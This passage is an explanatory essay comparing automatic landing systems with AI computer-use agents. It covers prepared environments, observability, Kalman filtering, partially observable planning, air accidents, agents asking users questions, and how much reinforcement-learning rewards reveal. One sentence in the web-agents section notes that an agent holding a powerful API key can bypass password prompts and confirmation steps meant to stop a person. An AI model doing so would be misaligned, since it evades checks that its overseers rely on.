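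American approval criteria of the period required about 95 automatic landings in 100 to be within 27 feet of the centre line and inside a 1,500-foot stretch of runway, in headwinds up to 25 knots, tailwinds up to 10 and crosswinds up to 15. By then accuracy was a smaller worry than safety and reliability, which Charnley named as the outstanding problem for airlines. Their eventual solutions included duplicate and triplicate equipment.

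### The work outside the aircraft

By 1967 successful demonstrations of automatic landing went back decades, and Osder blamed the delay in putting it into airline service mainly on "operational procedures rather than individual technical problems". He wrote that designers could improve a landing system by giving it more information about things that vary, such as wind and the exact shape of the beam, or airports and crews could make those things vary less by standardising the approach. He added that wider and longer runways could often take the place of electronics, since they would ease many of the problems.

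Automatic landing also depended on the shape of the ground in front of the runway. A radio altimeter measures the distance to the ground below, so rising ground looks like a fast descent. At Pittsburgh, a hill before the runway would have given the autopilot a false sink rate just as the flare began. Because the system smoothed its readings over a second or more, the error would have persisted after the ground levelled out. Better filtering could remove the effect of a brief bump but not of a long hill. An international aviation meeting recommended that airports avoid changes of slope under the last 75 feet of the descent, which meant moving earth or lengthening runways at a cost of about $1,000 a foot.

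The radio beams need protection too, because aircraft and vehicles near the antennas reflect and bend the signal. The FAA has reported several cases in which autopilots followed a disturbed signal and pitched or rolled too far. Airports therefore mark out critical areas around the antennas. In the United States, controllers keep these areas clear for an aircraft on final approach when the cloud base is below 800 feet or visibility is under 2 miles. The FAA (2023) warns that even then controllers may let the aircraft ahead pass through the localizer's area unless the cloud base is below 200 feet or visibility along the runway is under 2,000 feet.

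An automatic landing on a fine day can therefore be riskier than one in fog. In November 2011 a Singapore Airlines Boeing 777 landed automatically at Munich in weather that did not require the strictest protection. An aircraft taking off ahead disturbed the localizer signal, and the 777 followed it off the side of the runway. Nobody was hurt. In fog, controllers space aircraft farther apart so that each one has left the protected area before the next relies on the signal, so busy airports handle fewer flights.

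The FAA's *ENR 5.7* lists what pilots should consider before they use an automatic landing system: the slope of the runway, the ground before it, the quality of the radio signal and any current notice that part of the signal is unusable. Pilots also have to tell controllers what they intend to do and be ready to disconnect the system. The FAA checks runways for automatic landing only where it publishes procedures for very low visibility.

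Finally, the system has operating limits. *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022), a rule from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, requires a manufacturer to show that the aircraft lands accurately across a range of weights, flap settings, winds and beam characteristics. If it can do so only within part of a range, that part becomes a limit. For the Boeing 747-400, the limits are 25 knots of headwind, 25 of crosswind and 10 of tailwind, and with one engine out the crosswind limit drops to 5. Beyond these limits, the pilot lands by hand or diverts. Pilots thus kept the hardest landings, in strong and gusty winds, while automatic landing took over those that were difficult for people only because they couldn't see.

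A *prepared environment* is one that people have altered or regulated to simplify a machine's task. The runway, with its radio beams, flattened approach, protected zones and wind limits, is a clear example. Preparation helps explain why automatic landing came when it did, though it does not explain all early flight automation, since Sperry's stabiliser needed nothing on the ground. In 2020, half a century after the Caravelle's first landings in fog, Airbus completed trials in which an airliner took off and landed using cameras and image recognition instead of radio beams. Without the beams, passengers might have waited decades longer for automatic landing.

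### Websites that people can read and programs can't

Most websites have no equivalent of the radio beams that guide aircraft to a runway. Their designers lay them out for people to look at and change them whenever they like. An airport has to publish a notice when its glide slope is out of service, but a travel site can move its "book" button without notice.

An agent in a browser usually receives a screenshot, a version of the page's underlying code, or both. *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (Lù, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) explains the drawbacks of each. A screenshot leaves out anything hidden, such as the options in a closed drop-down menu. The code includes them, but also layout instructions that can run to more than a million tokens, the fragments of text that language models process and providers charge for. Feeding pages of that size to GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, at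 each of 20 steps would have cost about $40 for one task. The code also changes when developers rebuild a site with newer tools, even if the page looks the same to a visitor.

Programs have long been able to use some websites through an application programming interface, or API, which accepts requests and returns answers in a fixed format. A request might be "create an invoice for supplier 114, £250, due on 1 March". The program has no buttons to find, and a redesign of the site's pages needn't affect the API. But an API usually allows far fewer actions than the pages do, and the operator may block a program that calls it too often. Lù and colleagues also warn that an agent with a powerful API key can bypass the password prompts and confirmation steps that would stop a person.

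Lù and colleagues discuss a "hybrid" agent by Song and colleagues, which called APIs where it could and used the browser otherwise. On WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of sites such as a shop, a forum and a code repository, it finished over a third of the tasks, more than 20 percentage points above an agent that only browsed. Today's agents are far better at reading screens than those models from around 2024, so the gap may have narrowed, although working through code still tends to cost less than working through a browser.

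People have tried to prepare the web for machines before. In 2001 the computer scientist James Hendler described a Semantic Web, in which sites would publish data in a form that programs could interpret, and agents would find and use services for people. Six years later he published an article asking where the intelligent agents were. In the 2025 review *Intelligent Agents*, Charpenay finds that capable agents now exist but make little use of that work. They treat websites as text and pictures, even where a structured version exists, as it does for much of Wikipedia. Charpenay also checked four airline booking pages from an early agent test, and none had a standard web form in its original code because scripts built the booking box after the page loaded.

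The latest attempt has stronger backing. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common format for offering tools to language models. Amazon opened its advertising system to agents through it in February 2026, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. WebMCP, a proposal that Google's Chrome team supports, extends the idea to ordinary web pages. A site's developer registers a tool with a name, a description and a list of inputs, for example a flight search that takes two cities and a date. An agent in the browser can then call the tool directly instead of guessing what each box and button is for (Chrome for Developers, 2026). Google advises developers to use no more than 500 characters for a tool's description and 1,500 for its output, according to InfoQ (2026).

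By mid-2026 WebMCP was still an experiment, a community draft and not yet a formal web standard. Developers could first test it on live sites with Chrome 149, in a trial that Google announced in May. Google said in *15 updates from Google I/O 2026* (Chrome for Developers, 2026) that its browser assistant, Gemini, would support WebMCP "soon" and that consumer brands were trying it out. Microsoft set up a trial in its Edge browser, with an end date of 17 November 2026 given on its *WebMCP* page. The Chrome team's notice of its trial, *Intent to Experiment*, listed "No signal" for the makers of Firefox and Safari, meaning that neither had taken a public position.

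Lù and colleagues want to go further and design a separate web interface for agents from the start. It would give an agent only the information it needs, let a person pause the agent and change its task, and queue agents so that they don't slow the site down for people. They list principles but deliberately offer no prototype, because they think site owners, researchers and users should design the interface together.

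How far this kind of preparation spreads may depend on money. Osder noticed that no single airline could buy a better landing system, because half of it belonged to the airport. An airline that already had radio altimeters would want airports to flatten the ground rather than install a new radar that needed different receivers. The web has the same problem and no equivalent of an aviation authority to settle it. Site owners have little reason to register tools until many agents use them, and agent makers cannot rely on tools that few sites offer. Some owners don't want agents. An airport gains when more aircraft can land, but a shop that earns money from advertisements on its pages may lose income if a program skips them. Many sites already use puzzles to keep automated visitors out, and Lù and colleagues point out that these get harder for people as programs get better at solving them.

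### Whether preparation only moves the difficulty

One objection is that a prepared environment does not make a task easier and only hands the hard part to someone else. Automatic landing needed surveyors, antenna engineers, controllers and trained crews. Early WebMCP users quoted by InfoQ make a similar complaint that the agent gets a better way to operate the site, but someone still has to tell it the company's rules, the customer's situation, which exceptions apply and when to pass a case to a person. In the earlier invoice example, a payment tool would spare the agent from having to find the right button, but it would not show that a colleague had already settled one of the invoices by phone.

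The usual reply is that most successful automation has worked this way. Manufacturers printed barcodes on tins of soup, so shops didn't need machines that could recognise the tins. A dishwasher can clean plates without scrubbing them as a person would because its owner loads them into racks where the water can reach. Shifting the difficulty from the machine to its surroundings is worthwhile when people can do the hard part once and use the result many times. A localizer serves every suitably equipped aircraft that lands on its runway for years, and the aircraft's receiver also works at other airports that have localizers.

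That reply is convincing for the mechanics of office work but much weaker for the exceptions. One well-made tool for booking a flight could serve millions of agents and save each of them from interpreting the page again. But if a supplier is allowed to pay late because of a promise made over lunch, that fact matters to one company, perhaps for one month, and somebody has to write it down before any program can use it. Writing down every such fact might take longer than doing the work. Airports never had this problem, because the facts that matter for a landing are few and change slowly.

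Better agents could also make the preparation less necessary. Charpenay reports that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic completed 56% and 61% of the tasks in a 2025 test on live websites built for people. Since then, agents have become almost faultless on short, well-defined office jobs. This is the other approach Osder described, in which the machine handles variation that nobody has removed, and engineers in 1958 could hardly have used it. If agents keep improving, the interfaces may matter mainly for cost and safety, and the missing facts will remain the harder problem.

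## What the machine can measure and what stays hidden

Some facts that matter for a task never appear on any instrument or screen. In the altitude example, no instrument measured the downdraught, but the autopilot still cancelled it because the sinking air changed the height readings. The promise made to a supplier over lunch may leave no trace until the supplier complains. Control engineers have an exact test for whether a machine can work out a hidden fact from its readings.

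### Height and vertical speed

Two of the aircraft's twelve numbers are its height h and its vertical speed v. If the vertical speed stays constant, the height after one second is h + v.

If an aircraft's only instrument is an altimeter, two readings are enough to give both its altitude and its vertical speed. For example, if the altimeter reads 3,000 m and then 3,005 m a second later, the aircraft is climbing at 5 m/s.

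Now suppose the only instrument measures vertical speed. Two aircraft climbing at 5 m/s, one at 1,000 m and the other at 3,000 m, would produce the same readings for as long as they climbed at that rate. A pilot who knew the starting height could add up the climb from then on. But if the instrument read 0.1 m/s too high, the calculated height would be 360 m too high after an hour, and no later reading would reveal the error.

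The test writes each reading as a combination of the starting height and vertical speed, and keeps only the multipliers.

| Instrument | First reading | Second reading | Rows of multipliers | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 1·h + 0·v | 1·h + 1·v | (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 2 |
| Vertical-speed indicator | 0·h + 1·v | 0·h + 1·v | (0, 1) and (0, 1) | 1 |

The *rank* is the number of rows that add new information, meaning rows that can't be produced by combining earlier ones. The system is observable if the rank equals the number of unknowns, which is two here. It is observable with the altimeter but not with the vertical-speed indicator, whose second row repeats the first.

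The same recipe works for any linear system. If each step turns the state x into Ax and the instruments read Cx, the engineer stacks C, CA, CA² and so on, with as many blocks as there are unknowns, and checks whether the rank equals the number of unknowns, as lecture notes from UC Irvine explain. Here A has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and C is (1, 0) for the altimeter. If the system fails the test, more readings don't help. For example, if height doesn't affect the first two vertical-speed readings, it won't affect later ones. If the system passes and the readings contain no noise, a short run of them gives the state exactly, as lecture notes from Stanford show. Gilbert (1963), in *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems*, credits the concept to the engineer Rudolf Kalman.

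A machine can recover a hidden quantity if that quantity eventually affects something an instrument measures, in a way that nothing else could explain. Vertical speed changes height, so an altimeter is enough to recover vertical speed. In this model height has no effect on vertical speed, so measuring vertical speed alone is not enough to recover height.

### Combining imperfect sensors

Real altitude readings are noisy. If each reading is typically off by 3 m, the difference between two of them is typically off by about 4 m. A vertical speed calculated from readings one second apart is then off by about 4 m/s, nearly as large as the climb rate itself.

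Engineers estimate the hidden quantities by running a model of the aircraft alongside the real one. The computer gives the model the same commands, compares the predicted readings with the actual ones, and corrects its estimate of the aircraft's state to bring the two closer together. In lecture slides from Lund University, Johnsson (2017) calls such a program an observer. The Kalman filter, which dates from about 1960, is an observer that also calculates how large each correction should be.

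Suppose the filter predicts a height of 3,000 m with a typical error of 3 m, and a satellite receiver then gives 3,012 m with a typical error of 6 m. The filter squares the errors, to 9 and 36, and gives the new reading a weight of 9 ÷ (9 + 36), or 0.2. It therefore moves its estimate by a fifth of the 12 m difference, to 3,002.4 m. The squared error falls to 0.8 × 9 = 7.2, so the typical error is now about 2.7 m, smaller than that of either source. Over the next second, gusts make the estimate less certain. If they add 1.8 to the squared error, it returns to 9, and the next satellite reading gets the same weight.

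This works especially well when sensors have opposite weaknesses. Gyroscopes and accelerometers respond at once, but their errors add up over hours. Satellite positions fluctuate from one reading to the next, but their errors don't build up. The filter combines them. It can then discard the old readings, because its estimate and the likely size of its error are all it needs for the next step.

Uncertainty adds little difficulty to this kind of control. If the system is linear, its random errors follow a bell curve, and the penalty grows with the square of the deviation, the best controller acts on the estimate as if it were true. An aircraft estimated to be 10 m low should climb as if it were 10 m low. Engineers can therefore design the autopilot separately from the filter that produces the estimate.

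### When the best action depends on the odds

If an agent is 90% sure an invoice is unpaid, paying 90% of it makes no sense, and the best step may be to check first. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) sets out the general form of such problems. In a *partially observable decision problem*, the agent knows the possible states, actions and rewards, and how likely each result is, but not which state it is in. It keeps a probability for every state, together called its *belief*, and the best action depends on those probabilities.

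The usual teaching example has two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. Finding the prize earns 10 points, finding the tiger loses 100, and each listen at the doors loses 1. A listen indicates the correct door 85% of the time. Opening a door without listening is worth −45 points on average. After one listen, opening the more promising door is still worth −6.5, because the 15% chance of finding the tiger outweighs the likely prize. If a second listen agrees with the first, the chance of being right rises to 97% and opening is worth about +6.7. Listening is therefore the right way to start, even though it earns no points and doesn't move the tiger.

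The agent updates its belief after each observation with a rule that *POMDP Tutorial*, a set of lecture slides, gives in full:

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) × Σ<sub>s</sub> P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum predicts which states the action a probably led to, and the first factor gives more weight to those in which the observation o was likely. The Kalman filter does the same calculation for linear systems with bell-curve errors, where a few numbers describe the whole belief.

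Without that simplification, a plan can become enormous, because it has to specify an action for every sequence of observations that might occur. With ten possible observations at each step, there are 10²⁰ sequences after 20 steps. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proved that if the agent sees the whole state, as programs in some simulated dogfights have done, a computer can find the best plan in polynomial time, which grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. If the agent sees only part of the state, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Most computer scientists expect those problems to need exponential time. Even with unlimited preparation, an agent most likely could not follow the best plan efficiently. *On the undecidability of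 probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* later proved that no program can solve every case when tasks have no fixed end.

These theorems describe the worst cases, so they do not show that office work is hard. Some partially observable problems cannot be solved efficiently, but paying invoices may not be one of them. Accepting a nearly best plan does not make the worst cases easier, but it does help when observations are informative. Golowich and colleagues (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, proved that it helps in problems where different beliefs about the state lead to clearly different observations.

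*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) requires only a weaker condition, that a guess based on a single observation is right with at least some fixed probability, whatever the true state is. If that probability is 20%, the chance that 20 guesses in a row are all wrong is about 1%. The agent doesn't know which guess was right, but it can keep track of the odds and plan from its recent history. Planning time then grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. Because the condition concerns only the observations, a better sensor can make planning feasible even if the system itself doesn't change.

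All these results assume that the agent starts with a list of every possible state and the odds of moving between them. Nobody has such a list for a company. The theorems also measure how hard it is to find the best plan, not how good that plan is. If a promise to a supplier leaves no trace, the agent can only act on the more likely possibility. That plan may be trivial to find, but the agent will still sometimes pay the wrong sum.

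### An expense claim

*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a test of computer-use agents from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong and its collaborators, includes an expense claim task with several kinds of hidden facts. The user has attended an AI conference and given a talk at Stanford, and wants to be reimbursed for registration, flights and lodging. The agent starts with the employer's reimbursement guide open, along with browser tabs for the user's email, bank and expense system.

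| What the agent needs | Where it is | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The account code for each type of cost | Well into the reimbursement guide | Read that far before filling in the form |
| The cost of each flight and stay | Receipts in the mailbox and charges at the bank | Match one against the other |
| The employee number and cost centre | An expense report the user submitted earlier | Find and open the old report |
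| A change to the claim | An email that arrives during the work | Notice it and revise earlier decisions |
| How to settle an inconsistency in the evidence | Nowhere on the computer | Ask the user |

One recorded run took 493 steps across five applications. At step 102 the agent opened a receipt for four nights in Menlo Park, which totalled $2,353.99, made up of $1,846.00 for the nights, $260.61 for service and $247.38 in tax. At step 139 it found the employee number and cost centre in the old report, the only place they appear. At step 249 it filtered the bank's records and found four travel charges to compare with the receipts. It submitted the claim at step 492 and scored 0.76 out of 1, losing marks over the location for a daily allowance and some missing images in the attachments. The late email and the question for the user appear in the paper's overview of the task but not in its step-by-step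 account of this run.

The facts in the first four rows of the table resemble vertical speed in the altimeter example, because no single screen shows everything but the screens together do. They are harder to recover than vertical speed, though. An engineer can calculate from A and C where vertical speed will affect the readings, but no equation links a claim form to an old report. If the user hadn't mentioned the report in the request, the agent would have had to guess that it existed. An altimeter also sends readings many times a second, whereas an agent may learn of a new email only when it next looks at the inbox. Finally, an expense claim has no short summary that would let the agent discard what it has read, so it has to keep codes, dates and amounts from hundreds of steps back.

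The agent cannot work out the item in the last row, even by reading every file on the computer, just as a pilot cannot work out an aircraft's height from a vertical-speed indicator alone.

### When flight instruments are wrong

The rank test assumes that the instruments work. When they don't, flying runs into the same trouble as the office.

On 1 June 2009 Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, was crossing the Atlantic on autopilot. Airliners measure airspeed with pitot probes, small tubes that face into the oncoming air. French investigators concluded in BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) that ice crystals had probably blocked the probes temporarily. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60, and the measured speeds no longer agreed.

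The flight control system rejected the data, disconnected the autopilot and automatic throttle, and switched to a mode with fewer protections, "reacting as designed", according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The captain was out of the cockpit. The two co-pilots made control movements that upset the flight path, did not connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it, and let the aircraft stall. None of the three pilots recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the first false readings, and all 228 people aboard died.

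The crew could have flown without the airspeed readings for a while, because at a given weight and altitude, a known pitch angle and thrust produce a roughly known speed. The procedure for lost airspeed readings relies on this. Carrying several airspeed probes gave little protection, because the same ice could block them all.

The Boeing 737 MAX failed in the opposite way, by acting on a bad measurement instead of rejecting it. Its MCAS system pushed the nose down when the wing seemed to be meeting the air at too steep an angle, and it relied on one sensor per flight to measure that angle. On 29 October 2018, that sensor gave false readings on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

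Indonesian investigators listed the reliance on a single sensor among nine contributing factors, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019). They also said that the flight manual and crew training left out MCAS, according to HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2019) reported that a similar failure contributed to the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX in March 2019, which killed 157 people.

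The Lion Air aircraft had a second sensor with accessible data, but Boeing's design did not let the computer use it, according to Code7700, a pilots' reference site. Boeing later changed MCAS to compare both sensors, as World of Aviation reported. A second sensor of the same kind adds nothing in the rank test, because its row repeats the first, but it is useful as a check. Two sensors can reveal a disagreement, and a third can usually show which one is wrong, unless they all fail together. The bank records in the expense claim provide a similar check, since a wrong receipt may look exactly like a right one until the agent compares it with the charge.

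### Asking the user

An office agent can ask the user for facts that no screen displays, which ought to make office work easier to automate in this respect. It can usually wait for the answer, too, since an invoice can normally be left until the morning. An autopilot that loses its airspeed readings has no such source, and the closest it comes to asking for help is disconnecting. When that happened on flight 447, the crew had only minutes to understand the problem while flying by hand.

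Agents sometimes use this advantage well. In another task in *OSWORLD 2.0*, an agent was completing a student's application for a US visa document when it noticed that the bank certificate showed $12,000 but the programme cost $18,000. It stopped before the final signature and asked for a new certificate. When the simulated user sent one, the agent noticed that it had the same account number and deposit date as the old one and asked about that too.

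Most agents ask users too few questions. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones, the best result for obtaining information that only the user had was 44.3%. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested computer-use agents with simulated users who left some requirements unsaid, mostly in tasks that involved finding information. On those tasks, only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 asked a question in more than 5% of runs, at 23.0% and 11.8%. Of the 609 questions that all the models asked, 53% were about a requirement the user had already stated, and only 24% were about one the user had left out.

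Users, like faulty instruments, can give an agent wrong information. In one *PersonaCUABench* task, an agent sensibly asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data for 2024, and all four runs failed.

Part of the problem is agents' habit of not asking questions, which developers can train away. *CLEAT* (2026) trained an agent to judge when a question was worth asking. In one test, the agent then asked questions about 85.6% of the vague instructions, and it correctly decided whether to ask in 84% of all cases, including those with clear instructions. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that answering agents' questions would raise their success rate by about 15 percentage points when the goal is incomplete or ambiguous, and by about 8 points when the background information is incomplete or ambiguous.

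Missing constraints are a harder case. Agents in *AM-Bench* did much worse when a constraint was missing than when it was ambiguous. Accounting for the estimated benefit of answers left that gap almost unchanged, at 33.6 points, but more than closed the equivalent gap for goals. A likely reason is that a missing goal is obvious, since the agent cannot begin without one, but a request with a missing constraint looks complete. An agent paying invoices has no reason to ask whether anyone made a promise over lunch, and answering questions about every such possibility would be about as much work for the manager as paying the invoices personally.

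## How often the machine learns whether it is doing well

Feedback can correct an action that is still under way, as when an autopilot climbs because the altimeter reads low. It can also change how a system behaves in later tasks, as when developers adjust a language model after finding out which of its attempts succeeded. Most autopilots use feedback only for correction. An altitude loop doesn't get better at holding height with use, because an engineer has fixed how strongly it responds to errors. An office agent needs feedback for both purposes, because engineers can't calculate equivalent settings for tasks such as processing an expense claim.

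### Thirty thousand readings and one verdict

A controller that reads its instruments 50 times a second takes 30,000 readings of each quantity during a ten-minute approach. Each reading shows how far the quantity is from its target and in which direction. The readings are not independent, since height barely changes in a fiftieth of a second, but each arrives in time to be useful.

One strong agent made an average of 318 tool calls (actions such as a click or a command) per task in *OSWORLD 2.0*, the test with the expense claim. The agent usually receives a new screenshot after it acts, but the screenshot doesn't show how far off it is or in which direction. A form with the wrong account code looks much like a form with the right one. Agents also fail to use some of the clear signals they get, such as a button that does nothing when clicked. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*,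 Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) classified 122 genuine failures from earlier agents' recorded runs. Bad planning and failures to check results or react to them far outnumbered wrong clicks and similar slips. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, agents spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and repairing their own errors.

When the task ends, the training system may return only a pass or a fail. Information theory measures how much such a verdict reveals in *bits*, where one bit settles a question whose two answers were equally likely. If the agent passes with probability p, the average information in the verdict is

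H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At a 1% success rate this comes to 0.066 + 0.014, or about 0.08 bits.

| Success rate | Bits from a pass | Bits from a fail | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.64 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 20% | 2.32 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 3.32 | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.08 |

At a 1% success rate, a pass is very informative, but it comes about once in 100 attempts, and each failure adds almost no information. Collecting one bit takes about 12 attempts, or nearly 4,000 tool calls. The bottom row matters to anyone who wants a dependable agent, because each attempt gives as little information when improving from 99% towards 100% as when improving from 1%.

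### Finding the step that went wrong

Suppose an agent fails to file an expense claim correctly because it copied the wrong cost centre at step 139 of 318. The usual training method makes every action in a successful attempt a little more likely and every action in a failed attempt a little less likely, so it makes the 317 sensible steps less likely too. Researchers call this the *credit assignment* problem. Training can single out the bad step only over many attempts, because that step turns up more often in the failures.

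Finding out whether a habit helps can take a long time. Suppose that opening the user's old expense report before filling in the form raises the success rate from 20% to 22%. Because measured success rates vary by chance, it takes about 3,300 attempts with this habit and 3,300 without it before the gap is twice its typical random error. At 318 tool calls per attempt, that is over two million calls. The same attempts can also help to judge many other habits, which reduces the number of calls needed per habit.

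Autopilots mostly avoid the problem of delayed feedback because their control loops are nested. The innermost loop measures the effect of its last command within a fraction of a second. A hard touchdown shows that something went wrong only at the end of a nine-second flare, but the recorded heights and sink rates show when the aircraft first departed from the flare rule.

### Practice in simulators

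The engineers who chose those gains needed longer-term feedback, which a simulator can provide with little computation by solving the equations of motion. A simulated ten-minute approach at 50 steps a second needs 30,000 updates of the aircraft's twelve numbers. If each update takes a few hundred arithmetic operations, the whole approach takes about ten million, which an ordinary computer today can do in well under a second. The program then resets the twelve numbers and tries another gain. The score is a physical quantity, such as the distance from the centre line or the sink rate at touchdown. The equations, and therefore the simulators, are less reliable in some conditions, such as a stall, so engineers still confirm their results in flight. Learning programs have since used fast simulation and measurable scores to race drones and fight mock air battles.

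Nobody has equations for how an employer's expense system will respond to a click, so developers have to build a working copy. *OSWORLD 2.0* uses copies of 31 web services, including email, banking and team chat, because live sites change their layout, block automated visitors and keep traces of earlier attempts. *OpenComputer* (2026), another test of computer-use agents, starts each attempt in a fresh *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer. When the agent stops, a program inspects the result, and the reward is the fraction of its checks that pass.

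These environments reset quickly and give numerical scores, but each attempt is slow. At five seconds per call, 318 calls take 26 minutes. Developers can run many copies at once, though they pay for the language model in each one.

Practice of this sort does seem to help. In a guest article, Abhishek Das, a co-founder of the web-agent company Yutori, describes training a model first on recordings of people's browsing sessions and then on simulated and live sites, with a reward for completing the task. Das writes that a year earlier, models trained mainly by imitation could reliably manage only five to ten steps, while Yutori's current model carries out tasks hundreds of steps long. Das also reports that skills learned on simulated sites carried over to real sites the agent had never visited. This is testimony from a practitioner with a product to promote, and it includes no success rates.

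A simulated copy of a bank can undo a payment, which a real bank may not be able to do. But a simulated office includes only the colleagues, promises and exceptions that its builders thought of.

### How much a verdict can teach

Language models learn most of what they know in *pre-training*, where they predict the next token in a large body of text and get the right answer after every guess. Later, in *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts tasks and the training system adjusts it according to the rewards.

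In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compared how much information pre-training and reinforcement learning provide. Pre-training provides about 3 bits per token for most of its course. In reinforcement learning, models of the time wrote more than 10,000 tokens on a hard reasoning problem before being graded once, or less than 0.0001 bits per token. Ord guessed that a software task that takes a person an hour and a half would require a million tokens, which would make the rate 100 times lower. He concluded that the shift to reinforcement learning had cut the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

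Ord cautioned that these figures are upper limits and that a model may learn far less from either method. Much of the text on the internet is hardly worth learning, whereas a verdict on a task is nearly always relevant to it. Scores for partial success could raise the limit above one bit, but Ord doubted that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from them.

Reinforcement learning works very well even though a verdict on an attempt carries very little information. It can take a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect results in a few hundred to a few thousand updates. Beren Millidge's *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative blog post replying to Ord, suggests that this is because all the information in a verdict concerns success, while nearly all the bits in pre-training concern something other than the task.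 Predicting a word in the middle of an attempt rarely affects whether the attempt succeeds. Millidge points out that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts token by token supplies far more bits but works less well than rewarding the outcome.

According to Millidge, learning from pass/fail verdicts works only if the model is already close to succeeding. If it never completes an expense claim, every verdict is a fail, so the model learns nothing. Developers therefore first train it on examples that resemble the job, until it sometimes succeeds. Older game-playing programs that learned from scratch needed vast amounts of play.

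Ord expects deep gains in the tasks that developers train on and fewer of the unplanned abilities that pre-training produced. Millidge also thinks the improvement stays close to the rewarded task. Das reports that skills carried over to unfamiliar websites, which suggests broader gains, but moving from one booking site to another is a small change compared with moving from bookings to a company's unwritten payment rules.

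Researchers also disagree about costs. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used results from OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times more computing to match the gain from 100 times more computing when the model is used. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the data behind this estimate are thin and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast.

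### Tasks that are easy to check

If verdicts matter this much, AI should improve first at tasks where trustworthy verdicts are easy to get. The AI researcher Jason Wei proposed this as a rule in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), which says that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easy the task is to check. Some tasks are much easier to check than to do, such as a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve and moments to check. Others are harder to check, since anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is healthy takes years. The comparison below applies the rule's five conditions to two tasks.

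| Wei's condition | Automatic landing | Expense claim at a real company |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on what a good result is | Yes | Mostly, though managers differ over exceptions |
| A check that takes seconds | Yes | A query may come back weeks later |
| Many checks at the same time | Yes, in a simulator | Only with more staff |
| A check that closely tracks quality | Yes, if the instruments work | Approvers miss mistakes |
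| A score that ranks results | Yes, in feet | Usually just approved or returned |

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped to found OpenAI, made a similar argument in a 2025 essay that MarketNews reposted. He asks whether a system can practise a task, which requires resetting it, attempting it many times with little effort and scoring each attempt automatically. He argues that ordinary software automates tasks people can write rules for, while trained models can also learn tasks whose results people can check. A classical autopilot belongs with ordinary software because its designers wrote out the rule, but being able to check landings in feet helped them as much as it would help a learning program.

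Wei supports the rule by observing that most AI tests are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because, as Wei acknowledges, hard-to-check tests rarely become popular, so there are few to compare with. The rule also covers only tasks that are "possible to solve", so any easily checked task that stays unsolved can be explained away as impossible.

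Evidence from 2026 is mixed. Mathematics has moved very fast where a computer can check each step of a proof, as the rule predicts. *OSWORLD 2.0* fits the rule less well. Programs check concrete facts for almost 90% of the total score, yet in June 2026 the best agent completed only about a fifth of the tasks, while agents passed more than 80% of the short tasks in the original OSWorld test. Both tests are easy to check, so the gap must have another cause, and the obvious candidate is the length of the tasks. Karpathy's condition that each attempt use few resources accounts for this better than Wei's five conditions, which concern only checking. The result does not refute Wei, who allowed a few years for such tasks to be solved.

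Models can also write a decent letter or summary, even though these tasks have no simple test of success, because pre-training gave them many examples to imitate. Ease of checking is therefore a better guide to where reinforcement learning will help than to what AI can do.

The accuracy of automatic landings was easy to check, but their safety was not, because dangerous failures are rare. Even if the first 2,000 landings at the Blind Landing Experimental Unit had all gone perfectly, they would have shown only that the failure rate was probably below about 1 in 670, which is not nearly enough assurance for an airline. Engineers had to make the rest of the safety case by analysing how each part could fail and by duplicating equipment. The same limit applies to an office agent that has processed 2,000 trial invoices without error, and its makers have no comparable way to analyse its parts.

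### When the grade is wrong

All of this assumes the verdict is correct. Dong and colleagues used two AI models and two groups of people to review 150 recorded attempts that five tests of computer-use agents had scored as failures. They found that 23 of the verdicts, or 15.3%, were wrong. In 16 cases the agent had done the task but the checking program rejected the result. In the other seven the task itself was broken, as when one asked for the battery level on a virtual computer that had no battery.

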